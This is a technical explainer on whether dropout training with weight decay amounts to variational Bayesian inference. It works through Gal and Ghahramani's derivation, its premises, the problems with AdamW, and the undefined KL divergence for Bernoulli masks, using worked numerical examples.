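# Dropout with L2 regularisation as a stochastic lower bound on a variational objective: what the equivalence claim assumes

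## Dropout, weight decay and variational inference

Dropout is a method for training neural networks that switches off a random part of the network at every training step. Practitioners use it to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. They often combine it with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. Both began as practical techniques, but in 2015 two research groups argued that training this way is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. In their account, randomly switching off parts of the network amounts to drawing its weights from a probability distribution, and training moves that distribution towards the one Bayes' rule would give. If they were right, any network already trained with dropout also provides an estimate of its own uncertainty, with almost no extra work.

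### Layers, masks and penalties

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a row of numbers x, one from each unit of the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and applies a fixed non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since the layer computes xW, each row of W holds the outgoing weights of one input unit. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The loss is typically the squared error for regression, and for classification it is minus the log of the probability the network gives the correct class. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples (a minibatch) and moves the weights a short step downhill.

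Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Each time they presented a training example, they removed each hidden unit with probability 0.5, so that no unit could rely on particular others being present. On MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a plain network was 160 errors. Dropping hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

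A year later Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013) proposed a finer-grained variant in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*. Dropconnect removes single weights where dropout removes whole units. In both methods the random choice takes the form of a mask, a set of zeros and ones that multiplies the layer's inputs (dropout) or its individual weights (dropconnect). A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the difference:

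```
full matrix W      dropout,            dropconnect,
                   input 2 dropped     one weight dropped

[ 2  -1 ]          [ 2  -1 ]           [ 2   0 ]
[ 3   4 ]          [ 0   0 ]           [ 3   4 ]
```

Dropping the second input has the same effect as setting the whole second row of W to zero. Dropconnect can zero any entry by itself, so this small layer has 16 possible dropconnect masks and only 4 dropout masks. (Authors who write the layer as Wx put a unit's outgoing weights in a column, and there dropout zeroes columns. Nothing else changes.)

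Here, p always means the probability of keeping a unit or weight, so a network that drops 20% of its units has p = 0.8. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), whose *Dropout* is the standard reference for the method, also use p this way, as do Wan and colleagues. Other authors and most software use p for the probability of dropping. Formulas that use p as the drop rate must be converted. For example, the variance of a mask scaled to mean 1 is p/(1−p) when p is the drop rate, but (1−p)/p when p is the keep probability, which gives 0.25 for the network above.

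The early papers used no masks at test time. Hinton and colleagues kept every unit and halved its outgoing weights, since twice as many units were now active. If units are kept with probability p, the weights are multiplied by p. In the layer above, the input x = (1, 2) gives (8, 7) with the full matrix, and (0, 0), (2, −1), (6, 8) and (8, 7) with the four dropout masks. With p = 0.5 the average over masks is (4, 3.5), exactly half the full output. After a ReLU the −1 becomes 0, so the second average rises to 3.75, while weight scaling still gives 3.5. In a deep network, weight scaling therefore only approximates averaging over masks. Srivastava and colleagues compared it on MNIST with the slower method of averaging predictions over masks drawn at test time. Matching weight scaling took about 50 draws, and further draws improved on it only slightly.

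Weight decay, or the L2 penalty, adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss:

loss = average error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls weights towards zero. For the matrix W above, the sum of squared weights is 4 + 1 + 9 + 16 = 30, so λ = 0.001 adds 0.03. Dropout does not require this penalty. Hinton and colleagues used the cap on incoming weights instead of weight decay in their MNIST experiments. When Srivastava and colleagues compared regularisers on one MNIST architecture, L2 alone gave 1.62% error, dropout with L2 gave 1.25%, and dropout with the cap gave 1.05%. The Bayesian argument for on/off masks concerns dropout with L2, so it does not directly cover dropout with the cap, which had the lowest error in that comparison.

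### From one set of weights to a distribution over weights

The L2 penalty had a Bayesian reading long before dropout. A Bayesian model of a network starts with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that expresses what one believes before seeing data. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the observed outputs in the data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

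p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the evidence, the average of the likelihood over all weights that the prior allows.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single set of weights at the peak of the posterior. Maximising the posterior is the same as minimising −log p(D|w) − log p(w), since the evidence does not depend on w. If the prior on each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/l², then −log p(w) equals l²/2 times the sum of squared weights, plus a constant, which is an L2 penalty. For regression with N examples and observation noise of variance 1/τ, dividing the objective by τN and dropping constants gives half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights, where λ = l²/(2τN). With l = 1, τ = 1 and 1,000 examples, λ is 0.0005. Ordinary training with weight decay and no dropout therefore already has a Bayesian interpretation,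 as a search for the most probable weights. This interpretation is limited because a single estimate discards the rest of the posterior, and with it the uncertainty about the weights.

Keeping the rest is hard. The evidence is an integral over every weight in the network, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. One chooses a family of simple distributions q(w) and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of the log ratio between the two distributions:

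KL(q‖p) = average under q of [log q(w) − log p(w)]

The KL divergence from q to p is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If q puts mass where p has none, the divergence is infinite or undefined, which causes considerable problems for interpreting dropout as variational inference.

The KL divergence from q to the posterior still contains the unknown evidence. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, set out the standard way round this. One maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

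ELBO(q) = average under q of log p(D|w) − KL(q‖prior)

The first term rewards weights that explain the data and the second charges q for moving away from the prior. Two lines show why this works. Substituting Bayes' rule into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖posterior)

and the left side does not depend on q, so any rise in the ELBO is an equal fall in the KL divergence to the posterior. Because that divergence is never negative, the ELBO can never exceed the log evidence.

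For example, a model might have a single weight w that is either 0 or 1. The prior gives each value probability 0.5, and the likelihood of the data is 0.2 for w = 0 and 0.6 for w = 1. The evidence is then 0.4, its natural log is −0.916, and the posterior probability of w = 1 is 0.75. If q gives each value probability 0.5, the ELBO is −1.060 and the KL divergence from q to the posterior is 0.144, which add up to the log evidence. If q gives w = 1 probability 0.75, the divergence is zero and the ELBO equals the log evidence. MAP estimation would return only w = 1, discarding the 0.25 posterior probability of w = 0.

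The argument assumes a fixed model. Tuning the prior or the noise level τ changes the log evidence on the left-hand side, so the ELBO can rise because the model fits better, even if q is no closer to the new posterior than it was to the old one.

### Estimating the bound from random draws

The ELBO contains an average over all weights that q allows and a sum over the whole dataset. Computing either exactly at every training step is impractical, so training uses random estimates of both. Each step draws a minibatch of M examples from the N available, draws weights from q, adds up the log-likelihoods and multiplies by N/M. With 60,000 training images and batches of 100, the multiplier is 600. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true expected log-likelihood. It stays unbiased if every example gets its own draw of the weights, because the average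 of a sum is the sum of the averages. When the estimate is differentiable, its gradient is also unbiased, and Kingma and colleagues cite the standard result that gradient steps of suitably shrinking size then converge to a local optimum of the bound.

Separate draws for each example also make the estimate less noisy. If a whole minibatch shares one draw, the examples' errors are correlated, and past some point a larger batch no longer reduces the noise. Dropout normally draws a new mask for every example. Wan and colleagues insisted on separate masks for dropconnect because they found that one mask shared by 128 examples did not regularise the network enough.

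A stochastic bound is a random estimate of this kind whose average is a lower bound on the log evidence, although individual estimates can exceed the log evidence. In the one-weight model with q split evenly, the log evidence is −0.916. A draw of w = 1 gives −0.511, which is above it, and a draw of w = 0 gives −1.609. Their average is −1.060, which is below the log evidence, as the bound requires.

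McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016) used the phrase more loosely in *Robustly representing uncertainty through sampling in deep neural networks*, writing that Gaussian dropout or dropconnect with L2 regularisation optimises a "stochastic lower-bound of the variational objective function". Their variational objective is the negative of the ELBO, a loss to be minimised. They replaced its KL term with an L2 penalty that is never larger, so the new quantity is a lower bound on the loss. Its negative is therefore at least as large as the ELBO and may exceed the log evidence, which makes this a much weaker result than a lower bound on the evidence.

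### The claim of 2015

The inventors of dropout compared it with Bayesian methods but treated the two as distinct. Hinton and colleagues presented dropout as a simpler alternative to Bayesian model averaging. Bayesian averaging weights each model by its posterior probability, whereas dropout with p = 0.5 gives every thinned network equal weight. Srivastava and colleagues called the Bayesian weighting "the more correct approach" and measured how much worse dropout performed. On a small genetics dataset, a Bayesian neural network scored 623 bits, a dropout network 567 and a standard network with early stopping 440, where higher is better. Wang and Manning in 2013 and Maeda in 2014 were already looking for a closer connection by studying dropout from a Bayesian perspective. Kingma and colleagues credit Wang and Manning with showing that a Gaussian version of dropout optimises a lower bound on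 the evidence.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) claims that a network of any depth and with any non-linearity, with dropout before every weight layer, is "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. The approximating distribution q is the one that dropout generates by setting random rows of the trained weight matrices to zero. Minimising the dropout loss with its L2 term then minimises the KL divergence from q to the model's posterior, for a suitable choice of the prior length-scale l and the precision τ. Gal and Ghahramani stressed that they had made no simplifying assumptions about how people use dropout, and they extended the result to dropconnect and multiplicative Gaussian noise. Kingma and colleagues argued in the same year that training with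 Gaussian masks also maximises a variational lower bound, but under a different prior and without the L2 term. *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* (2019) later treated the dropconnect version, again with L2 regularisation.

On this reading, the equal weighting of thinned networks is no longer an obstacle, because the mask probabilities are a fixed part of q and training fits the shared weights, which determine where q puts its mass. Replacing the KL term with an L2 penalty needs the most scrutiny. Random draws of the masks estimate the likelihood term, but they do not justify the form of the penalty.

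Gal and Ghahramani's practical proposal was Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which leaves the masks on at prediction time, runs the same input through the network T times with new masks and takes the mean of the outputs as the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues had already tried this averaging, but Gal and Ghahramani also used the variance of the outputs to estimate uncertainty. If the masks are draws from an approximate posterior, this variance measures uncertainty about the weights, and adding the noise variance 1/τ gives the total predictive variance for regression. For example, four passes that return 2.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.0 have mean 2.0 and variance 0.08, so with τ = 10 the predictive variance is 0.18.

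MC dropout needs no retraining, and Gal and Ghahramani found that ten forward passes could be enough for a reasonable estimate. They tested it on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using a ReLU network to extrapolate well past the end of its training data. With dropout turned off at test time, the network predicted a clearly wrong value and gave no indication of uncertainty. The MC dropout prediction was also wrong, but it had a wide spread that grew with distance from the data. When they replaced the ReLU with tanh, a function that levels off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded at any distance from the data.

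## How the dropout loss is turned into a variational objective

MC dropout has a Bayesian justification only if the loss that dropout training minimises is an estimate of the negative ELBO, up to a constant factor. Gal and Ghahramani argue that it is, by rewriting the loss for Bernoulli masks one term at a time. For regression they start from

loss = (1/N) × Σ ½‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × Σ ‖m‖²

The error term sums over the N training examples, where y is the observed output and ŷ is the network's output under a random mask. The penalty adds up ‖m‖², the sum of the squared weights in row m, over the rows of the trained weight matrices, and biases need separate treatment.

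### Rewriting the loss

Dropout code multiplies units by a random mask, whereas the weights are random in a Bayesian model. Since dropping a unit has the same effect as zeroing its row of weights, Gal and Ghahramani move the mask from the units to the rows in every layer. A forward pass with masks is then a forward pass through a network with randomly drawn weights W.

q is the distribution of those draws. Each row of W equals the trained row m with probability p and is all zeros with probability 1 − p, independently of the other rows. Training changes m but not p. At p = 0.9, a trained weight of 3 has mean 2.7 and standard deviation 0.9 under q. To give q a density, Gal and Ghahramani replace each of the two possible rows with a normal distribution centred on it, so narrow that its width is lost in floating-point rounding.

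The squared error becomes a likelihood once the model includes observation noise. If the noise has variance 1/τ, then

−log p(y|x, W) = (τ/2)‖y − ŷ‖² + constant

so half the squared error is the negative log-likelihood divided by τ, apart from a constant. With τ = 4.5, a single output that misses its target by 1 has half squared error 0.5 and adds 2.25 to the negative log-likelihood. For classification the usual loss already is a negative log-probability, and τ is simply 1.

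The negative ELBO contains the average of this quantity over weights W drawn from q. Gal and Ghahramani estimate that average with one draw of W per example. Drawing W from q is the same as drawing a dropout mask, so ordinary dropout training already does this. In the formulas below, N is the size of the dataset, whatever the batch size.

The remaining term is the KL divergence from q to the prior. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/l², the negative log prior of a row w is (l²/2)‖w‖² plus a constant. Under q, ‖w‖² equals ‖m‖² with probability p and zero otherwise, so the negative log prior averages (p l²/2)‖m‖² plus the same constant. Gal and Ghahramani substitute this average for the whole KL term. The KL divergence also contains the average of log q, which they treat as constant in m. They justify this for very narrow normals and a large number of hidden units, but critics object that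 the true divergence is infinite when q gives exact zeros positive probability.

Adding the pieces gives, up to constants,

negative ELBO ≈ (τ/2) Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + (p l²/2) Σ ‖m‖²

Dividing by τN does not move the minimum, and it turns the error term into the one in the dropout loss:

(1/N) Σ ½‖y − ŷ‖² + (p l²/(2Nτ)) Σ ‖m‖²

The two losses coincide when

λ = p l²/(2Nτ)

Setting p = 1 recovers the MAP formula for ordinary weight decay. Dropout contributes only the factor p to the penalty, and the rest of its effect comes through the random outputs ŷ.

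### The same steps for dropconnect

Gal and Ghahramani say that their result also applies to dropconnect. The only change to the derivation is that each entry of W independently equals its trained value with probability p and zero otherwise. The average negative log prior for one entry is p l²/2 times its squared trained value, plus a constant. Summing over entries gives (p l²/2) Σ ‖m‖² again, so λ has the same formula.

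The earlier two-by-two layer, with rows (2, −1) and (3, 4), confirms this at p = 0.5. Under its four dropout masks, the squared weights sum to 30, 5, 25 and 0, which average 15, half the sum without dropout. The average over the 16 dropconnect masks is also 15, because each weight is kept in half of them.

The penalty is the same for dropout and dropconnect, but their distributions q differ. With the input (1, 2), the layer's two outputs have variances 10 and 16.25 under either method. Their correlation is 0.90 under dropout, because dropping a unit removes its contribution to both outputs, and zero under dropconnect. If a later layer adds the two outputs, the sum therefore varies much more under dropout. The same λ and τ can go with quite different predictive uncertainty.

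Published derivations sometimes confuse masking whole units with masking individual weights. *A Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network-based Generalized Linear Model* (Jeon, Chang and colleagues, 2022) defines q with an independent choice for every weight and bias, which corresponds to dropconnect with masked biases. The network in the paper instead masks whole units and adds each layer's bias after the mask. The paper's λ for the weights is still correct, because the penalty depends only on each weight's marginal distribution, but its q omits the correlations between weights that unit masks produce.

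### What a value of λ implies

Solving the formula for the precision gives τ = p l²/(2Nλ). For N = 1,000, p = 0.9, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001,

τ = 0.9 / (2 × 1,000 × 0.0001) = 4.5

The noise variance is 1/4.5, or about 0.22, so the standard deviation is about 0.47. As a check, the two-by-two matrix contributes 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 to the negative ELBO. Dividing this by τN = 4,500 gives 0.003, which matches λ × 30.

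If the dataset doubles to 2,000 examples while λ stays at 0.0001 and l stays at 1, τ falls to 2.25 and the implied noise standard deviation rises to 0.67, even though the measurements are no noisier. Holding τ at 4.5 instead requires l² to double to 2, which shrinks the prior standard deviation of each weight from 1 to 0.71. Either way, the network now approximates a different model. To keep the original model, λ has to halve to 0.00005, because the prior counts once however much data there is, and its share of an averaged loss should therefore fall as N grows.

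λ fixes only the ratio of l² to τ, so in the original example any pair with τ = 4.5 l² produces the same loss and the same trained weights. The precision is 18 for l = 2, 4.5 for l = 1 and 1.125 for l = 0.5. If the masks give a prediction a variance of 0.08, as in the earlier four-pass example, adding 1/τ gives a total predictive variance of 0.14, 0.30 and 0.97 respectively. The user therefore has to choose l on other grounds. Gal and Ghahramani describe it as a belief about the function, where a large l means small weights and a slowly varying function, and a small l allows rapid variation.

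In their regression experiments, Gal and Ghahramani worked in the opposite direction. They set l to 0.01 for most of ten datasets, searched for the τ that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data, and computed λ from the two. An l of 0.01 gives each weight a prior standard deviation of 100. With 1,000 examples, p = 0.95 and τ = 1, λ is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a network with these settings has almost no weight decay. The formula allows this, but the prior is so wide that it barely constrains the weights.

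Software conventions also change the answer. Many programs leave out the ½ in the squared error or multiply the penalty by ½. Gal and Ghahramani note that implementations often divide the surviving units by p during training to keep the size of the outputs constant. A kept row is then m/p, and the KL replacement becomes (l²/(2p))‖m‖². The table applies each change separately to the example above, with a coefficient of 0.0001 and a single output.

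| How the code writes the loss | Formula for τ | τ | Noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ squared error, penalty λ‖m‖², mask entries 0 or 1 | p l²/(2Nλ) | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| Squared error without the ½ | p l²/(Nλ) | 9 | 0.33 |
| Penalty (λ/2)‖m‖² | p l²/(Nλ) | 9 | 0.33 |
| Mask entries 0 or 1/p | l²/(2pNλ) | 5.6 | 0.42 |

At p = 0.9 the rescaled mask makes little difference, but at p = 0.5 it quadruples τ.

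### Deep Gaussian process or Bayesian neural network

Gal and Ghahramani state their main result in terms of a Gaussian process, although nothing so far has needed one. In a Gaussian process, a function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, and the covariance function sets how closely the values at two inputs vary together. To build their covariance function, Gal and Ghahramani take a hidden unit with random incoming weights and a random bias, multiply its activations at the two inputs, and average the product over the distribution of the weights and biases.

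The exact average is an integral, which the derivation estimates with K random units that become the network's hidden units. This is a finite-rank approximation. For example, with 1,000 training inputs and 50 hidden units, the 1,000 × 1,000 covariance matrix has rank at most 50, and once the hidden units' weights are fixed, every function the model can produce is a weighted sum of 50 curves. Giving the weights in that sum a Gaussian prior yields a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors on both weight matrices. For deeper networks, the derivation feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next. The covariance function of the second process is an average over random biases, which the derivation estimates from a single draw.

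The construction results in a Bayesian neural network, in which the finite network is the model, its weights have a prior, and q approximates their posterior. In *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani use this simpler reading to extend the argument to arbitrary architectures, which need not correspond to any Gaussian process. The phrase "equivalent to an approximation" of a deep Gaussian process therefore covers two approximations. The finite network approximates the process, and q approximates the network's posterior. Adding hidden units improves the first approximation but does not make q more flexible.

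The Gaussian process reading helps explain which functions the prior favours, because it ties the choice of non-linearity to a covariance function. Gal and Ghahramani use this link to account for the difference between ReLU and tanh in their carbon dioxide predictions. The reading also affects weight decay. The K estimated terms have to be averaged, so unless the code divides the hidden activations by √K, the output weights need a prior variance of 1/K, which makes their λ K times larger. With 50 hidden units and the settings above, the first layer needs λ = 0.0001 and the output layer needs 0.005. If both layers use 0.0001, the prior variance of the network's output grows in proportion to K, and widening the network does not bring it closer to any fixed Gaussian process. The Bayesian network reading does not require this scaling, and it is enough for everything the dropout argument claims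 about weights.

### The premises

Written out, the derivation assumes that:

- the error term is a negative log-likelihood divided by a constant;
- every weight layer has a mask before it;
- biases have a prior but no mask;
- each layer's λ matches that layer's p and l;
- τ, l and p stay fixed while the weights train;
- the loss contains an L2 penalty, and the optimiser follows its gradient;
- each example gets its own draw of the weights, although one can also read that draw as a random variable belonging to the example;
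- the KL term and the L2 penalty have the same gradient in the trained weights.

Critics have concentrated on the KL term. Ordinary practice breaks several of the other premises, with consequences that range from harmless to serious.

Many networks have masks in only a few layers. In their image experiment, Gal and Ghahramani placed a single mask, before the last fully connected layer of a small convolutional network, and called this the usual way to use dropout in such networks. A layer without a mask has p = 1, so its weights take one value under q. They are therefore a point estimate, and the layer's penalty is the MAP penalty.

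In that experiment, they rotated a handwritten 1 in twelve steps. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes with different masks, the scores for the middle images were widely scattered. This scatter is a useful warning, but it reflects uncertainty only about the last layer's weights. All 100 passes share the same convolutional features, so changing the mask can't show whether those features are unsuited to rotated digits.

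Weights without a mask also act as adjustable parameters of the model, so a rise in the ELBO may come from a better-fitting model rather than a better q. Adding masks after the convolutions removes this problem. Gal and Ghahramani did this and reported a new best result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, but they had to average over masks at test time to get it, because weight scaling worked poorly in these networks. The premise can therefore be met in convolutional networks, but this requires training a new network, so it does not help someone who wants uncertainty estimates from an existing one.

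The treatment of biases matters less, since they are usually a small fraction of the parameters. Gal and Ghahramani give them a single narrow normal distribution, in effect a point estimate, with a separate length-scale l′. Dropout is not applied to biases, so their L2 coefficient is l′²/(2Nτ), without the factor p. A single λ for weights and biases is still consistent if l′² = p l², for example l′ ≈ 0.95 when p = 0.9 and l = 1. Leaving biases out of the penalty implies a flat prior on them. In either case, the model has no uncertainty about the biases.

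In a network that keeps 80% of its inputs and 50% of its hidden units, the weight-decay coefficients for the two layers should be in the ratio 8 to 5 if both layers share the same prior length-scale l. Practitioners usually set one λ for the whole network. With N = 1,000, τ = 4.5 and λ = 0.0001, this amounts to l = 1.06 for the input layer and l = 1.34 for the hidden layer, which is still an acceptable prior. But if someone tunes p with λ fixed, each new p also changes the prior, so any comparison between dropout rates also compares different priors.

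The precision τ has to stay fixed because the derivation divides the objective by τN. If training could also adjust τ, the rescaled loss would keep falling as τ grew, since a larger τ shrinks the penalty and leaves the error term unchanged. In the full objective, the term −½ log τ for each output prevents this, but the derivation drops it as a constant. With that term restored and the weights held fixed, the best τ for a single output is one over the mean squared error under the masks. This provides a check on any τ computed from λ. If the formula gives a noise variance of 0.22 and the network's mean squared error on its training data, with masks on, is 0.02, then the λ in use implies a noise variance eleven times the measured error.

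Some applications have no L2 penalty. Jeon and colleagues derive λ = p/(2Nτ) in a mathematical appendix, but the losses they list for their experiments contain only the error term. A λ of zero requires either noiseless observations or l = 0, and l = 0 means a flat prior with infinite variance, which cannot be normalised. Their method may still work. They trained a convolutional network on brain scans to predict anxiety scores, and its 95% intervals from MC dropout contained 98.1% of the test scores. When they fitted a regression to the network's features under each of 500 masks, the figure was 92.3%. These results are evidence for the procedure on that dataset, but that evidence does not depend on the Bayesian derivation of dropout.

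### Weight decay that is not a penalty

Practitioners often use "weight decay" and "L2 penalty" as synonyms, which is correct for plain stochastic gradient descent. The gradient of the penalty λ‖w‖² is 2λw, so a step with learning rate α subtracts 2αλw from the weights. This is the same as shrinking every weight by the fraction 2αλ and then taking the gradient descent step on the error.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that L2 regularisation and weight decay are not equivalent for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less. They proposed AdamW, which keeps the penalty out of the loss and shrinks all weights by the same fraction at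 each step. They proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces these steps unless the optimiser scales every weight's gradient equally.

This matters in practice for the dropout argument because *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard reference optimiser for Transformer language models. Gal and Ghahramani used ordinary Adam in their regression tests. Adam with the penalty in the loss is compatible with the derivation because it changes the route to a minimum but keeps points where the gradient of the whole loss is zero as resting points, whereas AdamW changes the resting points.

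Loshchilov and Hutter show that weight decay in a simplified version of AdamW, with fixed divisors, is equivalent to an L2 penalty whose coefficient for each weight is proportional to that weight's divisor. This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a separate standard deviation for each weight. In the example with N = 1,000, p = 0.9 and τ = 4.5, suppose the optimiser shrinks weights by 0.01 times the learning rate at each step. A weight with divisor 1 then has a prior standard deviation of 0.14, while a weight with divisor 0.01 has 1.4. A prior should be independent of the data, but this one depends on the training data because the divisors are computed from its gradients. Real AdamW also updates the divisors at every step, so the prior would change during training.

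*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that AdamW can converge only to points that meet the first-order conditions for minimising the unpenalised loss inside a box, where each weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ and λ is the decay coefficient. The limit arises because Adam's normalised step for a weight is at most about 1 in size, so it can balance a decay of λw only while |w| is below 1/λ. In MAP terms this resembles a uniform prior on the box, which has no term corresponding to (p l²/2)‖m‖². *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) gives the same box but notes that nobody has proved that AdamW converges to a solution. Dropout also adds noise to every gradient, so the box is at best a guide to what a real dropout network does.

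Momentum, which makes each step a running sum of past gradients, is a milder case. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) lists gradient descent with momentum among the methods for which decay and penalty differ. But with a constant learning rate, the decoupled version still has the resting points of an L2-penalised loss, and only the coefficient changes. A momentum factor of 0.9 makes the coefficient a tenth of its value under plain gradient descent. Someone who overlooks this will compute a τ that is ten times too small, but can correct it afterwards.

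The same confusion still appears in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which calls AdamW the closest gradient-based analogue of MAP inference with a Gaussian prior, and equates a decay of λ with a prior variance of 1/λ when the loss is an average over N examples. Even if the decay were an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² in the loss, the variance would be 1/(Nλ), because multiplying the averaged loss by N to recover the log-likelihood also multiplies the penalty by N.

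Decoupled decay has a different Bayesian interpretation. Loshchilov and Hutter summarise Aitchison's 2018 theory, in which the optimiser tracks the best value of each weight while the other weights keep changing. Shrinking the weights at each step then corresponds to a belief that these best values drift towards zero during training, whereas the dropout derivation needs a fixed prior on the weights of the finished network.

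For a dropout network trained with AdamW, the decay coefficient cannot be used as λ in τ = p l²/(2Nλ), and the trained rows m do not minimise the objective that Gal and Ghahramani derived. The simplest remedy is to put the penalty back into the loss. That may reduce accuracy, since Loshchilov and Hutter report about 15% lower relative test error on image classification when they decoupled the decay in Adam. The alternative is to keep AdamW, choose τ on validation data and check how well the spread of the MC dropout predictions matches the errors.

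## The KL divergence between dropped weights and a Gaussian prior

The derivation's last premise is that the KL term and the L2 penalty have the same gradient. Gal named this the KL condition in a 2016 thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Written out, it is

gradient of KL(q‖prior) = gradient of Nτ × (sum of λ‖m‖² over all rows)

where both sides are gradients in the trained weights m, and the factor Nτ undoes the earlier division by τN. The condition concerns slopes only, so the two quantities may differ by any amount that does not depend on m. For Bernoulli masks and a Gaussian prior, however, the left side does not exist, because the KL divergence is undefined for every m.

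### Isolated points under a smooth prior

The KL divergence from q to the prior is defined only if q is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, which means that every set of weights with zero prior probability also has zero probability under q. Dropout violates this condition when the prior is Gaussian. For example, a row of two weights is a point in the plane. The Gaussian prior gives positive probability to any region with area, but zero probability to any single point. Under dropout, q puts mass 1 − p on the origin and mass p on a point m. The set of these two points has probability 1 under q and 0 under the prior, so the KL divergence is undefined for every choice of m.

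Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, call this an approximating distribution singularity. (Ghahramani also co-authored the 2015 claim.) They illustrate it with two normal distributions in the plane. As long as both have some width in every direction, the distributions assign probability zero to the same sets, even if one is round and the other long and thin. If the thin one collapses onto a line, it puts all its mass on that line, which has probability zero under the round one.

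Hron and colleagues describe the divergence in such cases as undefined, whereas *Beyond Global Divergences* (Xu, He and Moka, 2026) follows the convention of setting it to infinity. The choice makes no difference to training, since a quantity that is infinite for every m has no usable gradient. More data does not help, because the posterior is the prior reweighted by the likelihood and so also gives each individual point probability zero. The KL divergence from q to the posterior is therefore undefined too.

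Replacing the KL divergence with one that stays finite is not enough to fix this. Xu and colleagues study a divergence with a parameter α between 0 and 1, which adds a penalty of α/(1−α) times the mass that q places where the prior has none. Under dropout, all of q's mass lies there, and the total divergence is 1/(1−α) for every value of m. With α = 0.9, it is 10 whether the trained weight is 3 or 300. Its gradient with respect to m is zero, so it cannot replace weight decay.

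### Narrow normals in place of points

Gal and Ghahramani replace the two points with narrow normals of standard deviation σ, so q has a density everywhere and the divergence is finite. The divergence is the average of log q minus the average of the log prior, both taken under q. The second average has an exact formula, but the first does not, because it involves the log of a sum of two normal densities.

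Gal's thesis approximates this KL divergence in the appendix *KL condition*, using a general proposition about a mixture of a fixed number of normal components in K dimensions and a standard normal prior. The proposition assumes that the components' variances do not depend on K and that the differences between their means follow a standard normal distribution. For large K, the KL divergence is then approximately the weighted average of the components' divergences from the prior, minus the entropy of the mixing probabilities. For a dropout row, K is the number of hidden units that the row feeds, and the two component means differ by m, the trained row. The assumption about the means therefore requires m to look like a draw from a standard normal.

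The proof depends on the components not overlapping. At a point w drawn from the component around m, the density of q is a sum of two terms, and the term from the component at zero contains the factor exp(−‖w‖²/(2σ²)). If m looks like a standard normal draw, ‖w‖² is close to K. With K = 100 and σ = 10⁻⁶, the exponent is about −5 × 10¹³. That term vanishes, and log q becomes the log of a single normal density plus log p. The same happens around zero. With a prior of variance 1/l², the result is

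KL(q‖prior) ≈ (p l²/2)‖m‖² + (K/2)(l²σ² − 1 − log(l²σ²)) − H(p)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of one mask entry, which is never more than 0.69. Only the first term depends on m, and it is the L2 penalty derived earlier, so with λ = p l²/(2Nτ) the KL condition holds approximately.

Hron and colleagues object that m may not be normal during training, and that ‖m‖² may not grow with K. Modern networks initialise their weights so that a row's length stays roughly constant however many entries it has. The conclusion still holds, because the approximation only needs m to be many multiples of σ from zero. If ‖m‖ is 1 at every K, the exponent at σ = 10⁻⁶ is still −5 × 10¹¹, so the small σ separates the components without a large K.

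*Deep Probabilistic Spatial Modeling for Multivariate Mixed-Type Responses* (2026) still uses this approximation. It replaces the mixture's divergence with a quadratic penalty and sets λ = p/(2N) for each layer, which is the formula above with l = 1 and τ = 1.

### Single weights under dropconnect

Dropconnect masks each weight separately, so every component of q is one-dimensional and the approximation cannot be justified by assuming large K. In *Deep Insights*, another chapter of the thesis, Gal still applies it to single weights in a linear regression, where each row has only one entry.

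Two inequalities limit the error in the formula above. *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (Ishibashi and Hino, 2021) uses a bound on the KL divergence between two mixtures that holds in any dimension. If the prior is written as a mixture of two identical normals, this bound implies that KL(q‖prior) is at most the weighted average of the components' divergences. The entropy of a mixture exceeds the average entropy of its components by at most H(p), so the true divergence is at least that weighted average minus H(p). The formula equals this lower limit, so for a single weight it is too low by at most H(p), which never exceeds 0.69 nats.

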